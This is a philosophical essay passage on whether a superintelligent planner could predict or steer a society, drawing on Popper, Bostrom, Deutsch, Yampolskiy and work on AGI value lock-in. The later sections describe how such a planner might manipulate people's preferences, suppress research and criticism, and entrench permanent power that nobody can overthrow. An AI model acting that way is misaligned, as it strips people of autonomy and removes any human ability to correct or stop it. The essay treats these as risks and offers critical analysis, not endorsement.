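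This suggests that S could rank its forecasts by how much power someone would need to upset each one. But the more S can discover and do, the fewer things it can safely assume it will leave alone. A human government can treat the coastline, average lifespan and the hours people sleep as nearly fixed for fifty years, while a superintelligence might learn to change any of them. S can still rely on its own intentions to some extent. If it cares about a reliable electricity supply and expects to go on caring, it can forecast that the lights will stay on, whatever it discovers about making fuel.

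### Could discovery come to an end?

All these difficulties would disappear if S had nothing important left to discover. Bostrom (2009) has argued that this could happen. *The Future of Humanity* proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. In later work, Bostrom calls a civilisation close to this point technologically mature.

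Bostrom's reason is that neglected capabilities tend to become easier to develop. If nobody pays for research on making fuel from sunlight, general progress in chemistry and instruments will eventually make the problem solvable with very little effort. How and when people develop a capability may vary a great deal without changing what they can eventually do. He compares this to forecasting the position of a traveller, which may be hard to guess after one hour even though we know where she will be after five.

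He also thinks we can work out some of these capabilities in advance through what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses established physics to study machines that nobody can build yet. In year 0, S could show that enough sunlight falls on the country to make all the fuel it needs, and that no law of physics forbids a catalyst that would do it. S would then know that the capability was possible without having the catalyst.

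Bostrom admits that the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it. Or people might keep doing research but never get round to developing some technology that is possible. Nobody could show at any particular date that either had happened, because a believer could always say that people hadn't tried for long enough. Bukharin's claim to know the direction of history but not its dates had the same weakness.

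In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch asks whether progress must end in catastrophe or in some kind of completion, and answers that it is unbounded (quoted in The Marginalian, 2011). The science writer John Horgan reports in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that he asked Deutsch whether he believed in a final theory of physics, and Deutsch replied that he guessed deeper theories would always reveal still deeper problems.

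He was right to call this a guess. The physicist Albert Michelson claimed in 1894 that the more important fundamental laws and facts of physics had all been discovered. Relativity and quantum theory proved him wrong within a few decades, and S should consider his mistake before announcing that it has finished. But the mistake doesn't show that such a claim will always be wrong. Horgan, who wrote *The End of Science*, still sees limits where Deutsch sees none. In *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch*, he says he has suggested that Deutsch's belief in endless science is wishful thinking.

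A more exact argument supports Bostrom's side, although he made it while discussing something else, the old idea that history moves in circles. He pointed out that any closed system with a finite number of possible states must eventually stop changing or repeat itself. A computer of fixed size is such a system if nothing from outside affects it. So S can't go on having new thoughts forever unless it gets more memory or learns new facts from outside, and with a fixed memory it would eventually have to forget old ideas to make room for new ones. This limit is real, but it is too distant to help anyone forecast energy policy. A memory of only 1,000 bits has about 10^301 possible states, and a machine that passed through a trillion of them every second would need more than 10^280 years to visit them all.

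Deutsch and Bostrom disagree less than they appear to. In a passage that New York Moves reproduces, Deutsch says that if the laws of physics permit something, only not knowing how can prevent it from being technologically possible. Bostrom would accept nearly all of that. His conjecture is about *capabilities*, or what people can do, while Deutsch is mainly interested in explanations. Explanations could keep growing even after capabilities were complete. Similarly, chess players still find new ideas in the opening, although the rules have hardly changed in five hundred years.

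Popper's argument depends on whether the remaining discoveries would still change what happens to people. If S has only obscure theorems left to prove, then statement 1, that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, is no longer true, and S can forecast the society as far as chaos and its other limits allow. But Deutsch counts moral, political and aesthetic ideas as knowledge too. A society that could build anything would still have to decide what to build, and somebody might have a new idea about that. Toby Ord, in a book that Masrani quotes at length, imagines humanity first making itself safe from extinction and then spending a long time working out which kind of future would be best. Such a period would make sense only if some of the most important questions were still open after the most urgent technical problems were solved.

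Bostrom says that having a capability doesn't mean using it in any particular way, or at all, and that its uses are often hard to predict. At the end of his shorter essay, he describes civilisation spreading through space as a sphere of technology that grows at a steady fraction of the speed of light and might be very simple to predict when seen from outside. The kinds of lives inside it, if there were any, would depend on how it began and developed. If civilisation reached technological maturity, S might therefore be able to forecast the sphere's size in a million years without knowing whether anyone inside would be happy.

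The blog Psybertron quotes Deutsch as holding that knowledge can grow without limit only if its future content is unpredictable. This means that a planner can't have both endless discovery and complete foresight, though it doesn't prove that knowledge will grow without limit. Even if S runs out of discoveries in ten thousand years, it will keep making them and acting on them until then, so that limit wouldn't help a government forecast the next fifty years.

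### Rivals and successors

A world with several superintelligences would be harder for any of them to predict. None of the writers discussed here treats this case directly, but their arguments apply to it fairly easily. Suppose a rival, R, advises a neighbouring country. If S already knows everything that R will think of, and does not interfere, it can watch R as it would watch human chemists. By Wolpert's theorem about distinguishable devices, at most one of the two could be sure of always predicting the other. If they are about equally capable, probably neither will come close to always predicting the other.

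They are also likely to interfere with each other's plans. Suppose that R discovers the catalyst in year 9 and its country starts selling cheap fuel abroad. S's plan for twenty reactors then fails three years earlier than S's own discovery would have made it fail. S has to foresee R's discoveries as well as its own, and R has good reason to hide what it is working on.

Competition also makes it dangerous to stop learning, or to ignore what one has learned. Bostrom notes that when a country in the past adopted policies that stopped its growth, other countries kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. He contrasts this with a *singleton*, a world order with one independent decision-maker at the highest level. A singleton would have no outside competitor, and new surveillance methods might protect it from revolt. So a planner could safely give up new knowledge to make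 the future predictable only if it had no serious rivals. Rivals could try to agree not to pursue certain discoveries. Such a treaty would help their forecasts to the extent that each could check what the others were doing, but it is difficult to check what others are thinking about.

If the rivals merged or shared all their knowledge, they would no longer surprise one another. But they would then form one larger predictor, which still could not fully predict itself.

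A successor is a more extreme version of what happens to S anyway. Suppose that in year 20 S finishes building S*, which is far more intelligent, and the government starts taking advice from S* instead. From then on, the country's energy supply depends on what S* discovers. S cannot list those discoveries in year 0, just as a chemist in 1900 could not list those of 1930. S is now in the position that humans were in when they first built S. It may know a lot about what S* is for and how well it did in tests. It may also be able to predict that S* will probably succeed without being able to predict how, as a weak chess player can expect a strong one to win without knowing which moves they will make.

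S* might look back and see exactly why S's forecast failed. If S* only watched, it might also predict S and the humans extremely well. But nobody is likely to build S* only to watch, and once it starts to give advice, its own discoveries can upset its plans. In this respect, replacing S differs only in degree from letting it learn. By the time S cancels the reactors, twelve years of study have already made it a stronger system than the one that made the forecast.

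## Can a planner steer a society without predicting it?

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, points out that its programmers did not know which move it would choose on each turn and could predict only that it would try to win.

Chess organisers use a formula for forecasts of this kind. Each player has a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score in a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

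1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a chess player with a 400-point rating lead has an expected score of about 0.91, and one with an 800-point lead has an expected score of about 0.99. An organiser can use the formula without knowing the rules of chess. As the gap between two players widens, the weaker one can predict the result more reliably, even though the stronger one's moves become harder to foresee.

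Popper's argument was about forecasting, so a planner might hope to avoid it by aiming at a result and dealing with whatever comes up. People who let a superintelligence plan for them might similarly hope to be sure of the result without understanding the steps it takes.

### Predicting something cleverer than yourself

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought people could not foresee even the outcome. Alignment Forum's *Event Horizon Thesis* quotes him describing the arrival of superintelligence as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In 1993 he wrote that science-fiction writers had perhaps noticed the problem first. They had once set their wildest technology millions of years ahead, but now felt "an opaque wall across the future" much nearer to their own time.

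Yampolskiy presents the usual argument for this view as a proof by contradiction. If a person could always predict a superintelligence's decisions accurately, that person could make the same decisions and so would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can always predict its decisions.

This proof resembles Popper's argument about the wheel, except that the forecaster lacks an ability instead of an idea. The proof works only if the person has to predict by thinking as well as the machine does. Someone who was bad at chess could have predicted Deep Blue's moves by running a second, identically configured copy. Kasparov could foresee some of its moves unaided, because when one player captures a queen, the other often has only one sensible reply. So the proof shows at most that no unaided person can predict *every* decision. Yampolskiy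 accepts that people may still do better than chance.

In a comment quoted by Yampolskiy, Nick Bostrom replied to Vinge that people might be able to predict quite a lot. A superintelligence with advanced technology could make the world conform to its values, so anyone who knew those values would know roughly what the world would look like. Since humans will create the first superintelligence, they may be able to influence its values, or at least guess them. Bostrom thought there might be only a few plausible sets of values, and that the world would probably settle into a state that was ideal by one of them. He also expected that if several superintelligences competed, economists could predict some of their behaviour.

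This is a conditional prediction that the world will come to suit a superintelligence's values if it prevails and keeps them, so Popper would have had few objections to most of it. But people who live under the planner need to know how it will reach its goal, as well as the final result. Yampolskiy notes that there are many routes to any goal, and that most of them have harmful side effects. Citizens would mind a great deal if the planner sacrificed them to reach its goal, as a chess player sacrifices pawns to win.

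In *Pessimism about AI Safety*, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the idea that knowing a system's goals can replace predicting it. They consider three possible meanings of "goal."

- It might be a summary of what the system tends to do, as when we say that rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them. In that case, somebody who says that a planner's goal is to protect people has already predicted its behaviour.
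- It might be something the system learned in training. Suppose engineers train a robot to find a red square in a maze. It may have learned to solve mazes, or it may have learned to prefer red floors, and they may not find out which until it gets hold of some red paint.
- It might be something that engineers wrote into the system directly. That would solve the problem, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call it a "technological fantasy" for the kind of trained system that is likely to become highly intelligent.

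Deep Blue's programmers had a much easier task because they had specified what counted as winning. A trained planner might have learned a set of values that isn't among Bostrom's few plausible ones.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that nobody can write a simple program that predicts with certainty whether a highly intelligent system will act safely. If such a program existed, the system could run it on itself and learn the result of its own deliberation without deliberating, which they think is impossible. They concede that the argument fails against predictions that are merely probable. For example, you can be fairly confident, without thinking it over, that you won't have ice cream for dinner. But they doubt that anyone knows how to attach reliable margins of error to such predictions when the system is much more intelligent than its judges.

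Chess ratings show how much evidence a reliable forecast may need. The organiser's formula works because the players have already played many games under the same rules. A superintelligence that has never run a country has no such record, and people can't safely let it build one by trial and error on a few hundred countries.

### How feedback works

A planner can also correct a society when it goes wrong, without having foreseen the trouble. Suppose an engineer has to keep a reservoir at a certain level. Each week, rain and consumption together raise or lower it by about a centimetre, and one week's change doesn't help her predict the next. If she does nothing, the changes partly cancel out, but after *n* weeks the level is typically off by about √*n* centimetres, which is 10 centimetres after 100 weeks. If she reads the gauge every week and lets water in or out to correct the level, the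 error stays at about 1 centimetre, even though she never forecasts the rain.

Feedback works less well if it comes late. If each reading takes 24 weeks to reach her, she has not yet corrected the last 25 changes, and the typical error is √25, or 5 centimetres. She also has to remember the corrections she made while waiting, or she will repeat them and overshoot, like someone who keeps turning a shower tap because the water is still cold.

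A planner needs some prediction, because she has to know, for example, that opening a sluice lowers the water. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a result that suggests she needs to know far more. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the "good regulator" theorem, which states that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this to mean that a controller must have the same structure as whatever it controls, so people could control a superintelligence only by building something equally dangerous. On that reading, a planner would need a model of her whole society before she could steer it at all.

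But Conant and Ashby proved something weaker. Roughly, they showed that the simplest of the controllers that do the job as well as possible always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. The engineer meets this condition if she lets out a centimetre of water whenever the level is a centimetre too high, and she can do that without a model of the clouds.

So a planner that steers by feedback can manage with short-range conditional predictions, but it needs better foresight when it can't undo its mistakes. For example, biologists have designed genes that could spread through wild mosquitoes and stop them from breeding. Whoever releases mosquitoes carrying these genes will be able to watch the effects but may not be able to reverse them.

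### Piecemeal and utopian engineering

Popper wanted politicians to act more like engineers. He wrote that "instead of posing as prophets we must become the makers of our fate" (quoted in Cornelissen 2014, *Politics between philosophy and polemics*). He called his method piecemeal engineering. The reformer picks one specific evil, such as unemployment or a disease, tries a remedy, compares the results with what he expected, and corrects his mistakes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the reformer pursues one goal at a time so that he can notice any harm he didn't intend. He tries to reduce misery and leaves people to seek happiness in their own way.

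The utopian engineer starts with a blueprint for a whole society and works out how to build it. Popper objected that people agree that famine is bad much more readily than they agree on an ideal society. He also argued that large reforms have many unintended effects, and that if a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which effect, so the government learns very little even from a disaster.

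A superintelligence could partly overcome the last of these difficulties. Statisticians can test several changes together by trying different combinations in different places. With a design that R. L. Plackett and J. P. Burman published in 1946, an experimenter can estimate the separate effects of eleven yes-or-no policies from twelve towns, as long as the policies don't affect one another. But policies often do, as when a new bus route improves people's health only if there is a clinic at the end of it. Trying every combination of eleven policies would take 2^11 = 2,048 towns, and more to separate the effects from luck. Still, a good enough planner could separate the effects of many more simultaneous changes than a ministry can, so this objection to large reforms weakens as the planner becomes more capable.

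Popper also did not think that a reform had to be small. In September 1967 every driver in Sweden moved from the left side of the road to the right in a single night, because trying the change with a tenth of the cars first would have been dangerous. *The Poverty of Historicism* allows for such reforms, since it holds that piecemeal and utopian engineers differ in practice less in the scale of what they attempt than in their caution and readiness for surprises. A superintelligence that ran a whole economy could therefore count as a piecemeal engineer if it waited for results and changed course when they were bad.

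### Does a fast planner still take small steps?

A superintelligent planner would find it hard to wait for the results of its reforms. Even if it thinks a thousand times faster than a minister, it can't make children grow up any faster. If it reforms the schools this year, it won't know for about twenty years how the pupils turn out as adults. If it reforms them again every month in the meantime, it is acting on forecasts rather than results, however modest each reform is. It could use early signs, such as test scores, but then it has to predict how well those scores indicate what sort of lives the pupils will have.

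Small steps can also add up faster than people can react to them. If a planner raises a tax by a thousandth of its current level every day, nobody will notice any single increase, but after a year the tax will be 44 percent higher. The planner might also be unable to reverse all of its steps together, even if it could easily reverse each one. For example, if the planner takes over a little more of the work in hospitals every year, after thirty years there may be hardly any doctors left who could run a hospital without it.

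A planner that introduces a policy everywhere at once also can't compare places with the policy to places without it. A weak government often gets such comparisons by accident, because some regions ignore its policies. A superintelligence with complete control of a country would have to exempt some regions on purpose to get the same comparisons.

Popper's method also requires that the people affected by a reform can say it has failed, and that their complaints make a difference. The philosopher Jeremy Shearmur, once Popper's research assistant, thinks *The Open Society and Its Enemies* pays too little attention to institutions, and doubts that mechanisms exist to give reformers the feedback they would need from citizens. An AI system could probably improve on this by asking everyone in the country what was wrong and reading all the answers. But if the planner also decides which complaints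 matter, it is still judging for itself whether its reforms have failed.

That is why the question remains open even if a superintelligence would be wiser than any minister. *Popper's Institutional Turn* (2017) quotes Popper's view that who holds power in a state matters little compared with how they use it and how much they have. He wanted institutions that would limit the damage a bad ruler could do, because he assumed that people would sometimes end up with one. Citizens who can't tell what a planner learned in training have the same reason to want such limits.

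A superintelligence could do what Popper recommended if it tried its policies in a few places, waited for the results, and left someone else with the power and the knowledge to stop it. But it would lose much of the advantage of its speed, and it might fall behind a rival that didn't wait.

### Making people easier to predict

A planner that doesn't want to keep correcting its course could try to stop people from disrupting its plans. Popper described how an ordinary government might come to do this in section 24 of *The Poverty of Historicism* (passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 860*, 2014). He argued that a government can easily centralise power but can't centralise all the knowledge in people's heads. A planner who can't find out what millions of individuals think will try to make them think alike, and so he has to "control and stereotype interests and beliefs by education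 and propaganda".

A superintelligence could collect much of the dispersed knowledge that Hayek thought no planner could have, so it would have less need to simplify people in this way. It might cope with fifty million different opinions. But it would not know what people would think of next, which would give it another reason to interfere with them.

Popper also pointed out that a powerful planner finds it harder to learn whether his plan is working, because people become afraid to criticise it. A superintelligence might get round their fear by studying what they buy, how they sleep and what their faces show. This would tell it how content they were with the choices they knew about. But people often discover what is wrong with an arrangement only when somebody proposes a better one. Patients in 1800 dreaded surgery, for example, but they could not have complained that their surgeon was withholding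 anaesthetics, because no surgeon had any. If a planner stops people from arguing, some criticisms will never occur to anyone, and the planner cannot discover those by observing people.

In section 32 Popper asked how someone could halt scientific progress. He was arguing against Auguste Comte and John Stuart Mill, who had explained progress by a tendency in human nature. Popper thought it depended on institutions, and to support this he listed the ones a government could control or suppress. *Popper's Institutional Turn* quotes the list: laboratories, journals, conferences, universities, schools, books, the printing press, writing and, finally, speech. Popper held that science needs competition between ideas, and that each idea needs people to argue for it and others to judge the argument.

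A planner might hope to stop near the top of that list by suppressing only the discoveries that would spoil its plans. Governments already restrict some technologies. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention the control of nuclear weapons, and a project that screens orders for synthetic DNA so that laboratories do not supply dangerous sequences. They propose similar limits on AI research, but admit it is hard to tell which research is dangerous, a problem they call the demarcation challenge.

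Discoveries that nobody has thought of are much harder to block. A government can screen for smallpox DNA because scientists know its sequence. To ban only the research that would upset its plans in unforeseen ways, a planner would have to know where each line of research would lead. Otherwise, it would have to either let some surprises through or ban a great deal of harmless work. The more certainty it wanted, the further down Popper's list it would have to go.

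A planner could also change what people want. If several forecasts would each come true once people believed them, it could steer by choosing which to publish. It could go much further with persuasion, schooling or drugs. Popper complained that when utopians find that people don't fit the new society, they set out to remake the people. Nobody can then test whether the society is a success, because anyone's dislike of living in it is treated as a sign that he needs more remaking. If a planner kept approval at 95 percent by changing what people want, that approval would not be evidence that the society was a success.

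Countries have limited what their people could learn, with some success. In the 1630s Japan's rulers forbade their subjects to travel abroad and restricted European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki. These restrictions lasted more than two hundred years, while people elsewhere invented steamships and better guns. In 1853 an American squadron arrived with both and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun's government fell fifteen years later. A planner that controlled the whole world would not face foreign powers with better technology.

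### How AI might lock in a set of values

Past rulers who wanted their arrangements to last forever had to leave them to other people. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper compared institutions to fortresses, which need a good garrison as well as a good design. When such arrangements failed, the people running them were usually the cause. Lenin's successors ran the Soviet state for more than sixty years before one of them, Mikhail Gorbachev, began reforms that helped end it.

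Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do anything humans can do with their minds, could remove this weakness. They think it would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and to maintain institutions that competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They do not claim that anyone will or should do this. Their mechanism has roughly four parts.

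1. The founders record their values digitally and keep many copies.
2. They also keep AI systems, or simulated human minds, that understand what the record means. When a new case comes up, officials can start a fresh copy and ask it.
3. The officials are themselves AI systems. They don't grow old, and other systems can check them for any drift in their goals and replace them.
4. The institution has so much more economic and military power than anyone else that nobody can overthrow it.

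The first part is the easiest to believe. Suppose each copy of the record has a one-in-a-million chance per year of getting a particular digit wrong. If the officials compare three copies every year and correct the odd one out, they lose the digit only when two copies get it wrong in the same year. The probability is about 3 × (10^−6)^2, or 3 in a trillion. With five copies, three have to fail together, and the probability is about 10^−17. At that rate a text of a billion digits would typically survive without error for a hundred million years, and the officials could add more copies. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so it doesn't cover a war or a flaw in software that all the copies depend on.

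In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a later work for the research group Forethought, William MacAskill describes other routes: rulers might stop dying of old age, people might design the minds that come after them, and people might alter their own minds so that they never want to alter them again. Each would remove a way that ruling values have changed in the past.

The other three parts of the mechanism are more doubtful. Error correction preserves whatever the founders put in, including their mistakes. If they trained their officials as badly as the engineers who wanted a robot to solve mazes trained their robot, the institution might paint floors red for a million years instead of doing what the founders intended. Systems that check one another for drift are not much help if they all learned the same wrong thing.

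Understanding the record will also get harder as the world changes. Suppose the founders wrote that nobody may own a person, and ten thousand years later people can merge their minds or lend out copies of themselves. A fresh copy of a founder won't know how to apply the rule until it has learned a great deal about this new world. While it learns, it may change its mind about what matters, as people do. If the officials reject every copy that changes its mind, they keep the founders' opinions but lose their judgement. If they accept such copies, the values can still drift. Even if the officials asked a thousand copies and followed the majority, they would have to decide how much each copy was allowed to learn first.

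Popper's own argument bears on the fourth part. An institution can't be sure of staying in power for a million years unless it is sure that nobody will discover a way to defeat it, and it can't be sure of that while anyone, including its own officials, keeps inquiring. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman could reply that a big enough lead makes any upset very unlikely, just as an army with tanks needn't worry about what opponents with bows and arrows might invent. That seems reasonable for a century or two, but over a million years even a very small yearly risk matters. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting that long, the institution would need a yearly risk of failure of no more than about one in ten million, and nobody has ever measured a risk like that for any government.

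Nobody has tried to steer a society this way, so there is no direct evidence on either side. Sceptics can point out that Hitler's thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years, but it lost a war against stronger powers, and the proposal assumes that the planner faces none.

### Would lock-in prove Popper wrong?

If lock-in worked, someone could correctly predict what values would govern a society a million years from now. That seems to be a prediction of the course of history, but it would not show that historicism was right. Historicists thought history already had a destination that a scientist could discover, whereas the founders of a locked-in society would have chosen one and forced everyone to go there. When Popper wrote that we must become the makers of our fate, he can't have meant that a few people should decide everyone else's.

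Lock-in also wouldn't contradict Popper's claim that nobody can predict history, because that claim depends on the influence of new knowledge, and lock-in works by cutting off that influence. How much of it the founders would have to cut off depends on what they wanted to make permanent. They could lock in a ban on slavery while leaving people free to change nearly everything else, and the rest of history would be as unpredictable as before. To lock in a complete way of life, they would have to prevent most of the changes that discoveries bring, and their society would come close to the silent one at the end of Popper's list.

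Lock-in might not always stifle the growth of knowledge in the way Popper described. A government that fears its subjects has to silence them, but an institution that nobody could overthrow might let them say what they liked. Philosophers could go on arguing about justice for a million years, and might even find out that the founders had been wrong, without changing the laws. Knowledge would then grow while the ruling values remained predictable. A superintelligence that promised never to act on its later discoveries would produce much the same result.

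People in such a society could still speak freely, but they would have lost the main reason for free speech. *Popper's Institutional Turn* lists, among the rules of scientific method, the rule that the game of science has no end and that anyone who decides a statement needs no further test has retired from it. Popper wanted politics to work the same way. By his standard, the founders would have given up testing on behalf of everyone who came after them.

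### What lock-in would cost

The loss of autonomy would fall mostly on people who did not agree to it. Every generation is born under laws it didn't make, but up to now each has been able to change them, if only by revolution. Under a successful lock-in, people would have to live under a rule even if a majority of ten billion had thought carefully about it and rejected it.

Pluralism would suffer too, even if the founders meant well. Popper warned in *The Poverty of Historicism* that an appeal for a common purpose, "however excellent", amounts to asking people to give up all rival moral opinions and the arguments they give rise to (reproduced in *Karl Popper on diversity of opinion and values*, 2016). He thought reason could keep growing only if nobody interfered with the variety of people's aims. If he was right, a society that fixed its purpose would be less able to notice that the purpose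 was bad.

The best argument for lock-in is that some features of a society are worth making permanent because they protect everything else. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish human dignity or democratic government, and few Germans find this oppressive. A worldwide rule that nobody may seize total power, or build a weapon that could kill everyone, might preserve more variety than it removed. Such a rule is closer to Popper's advice to fight definite evils than to a blueprint for society. But somebody would have to interpret the rule for as long as it lasted, and whoever enforced it would need enough power to be dangerous.

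Founders can also be wrong about which features deserve protection. The United States Constitution barred Congress from ending the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment to that clause until the same year. Because the protection had an end date, Congress could pass a ban in 1807 that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. A planner that wanted a feature of society to last could set a similar end date, after which people would be free to decide again.
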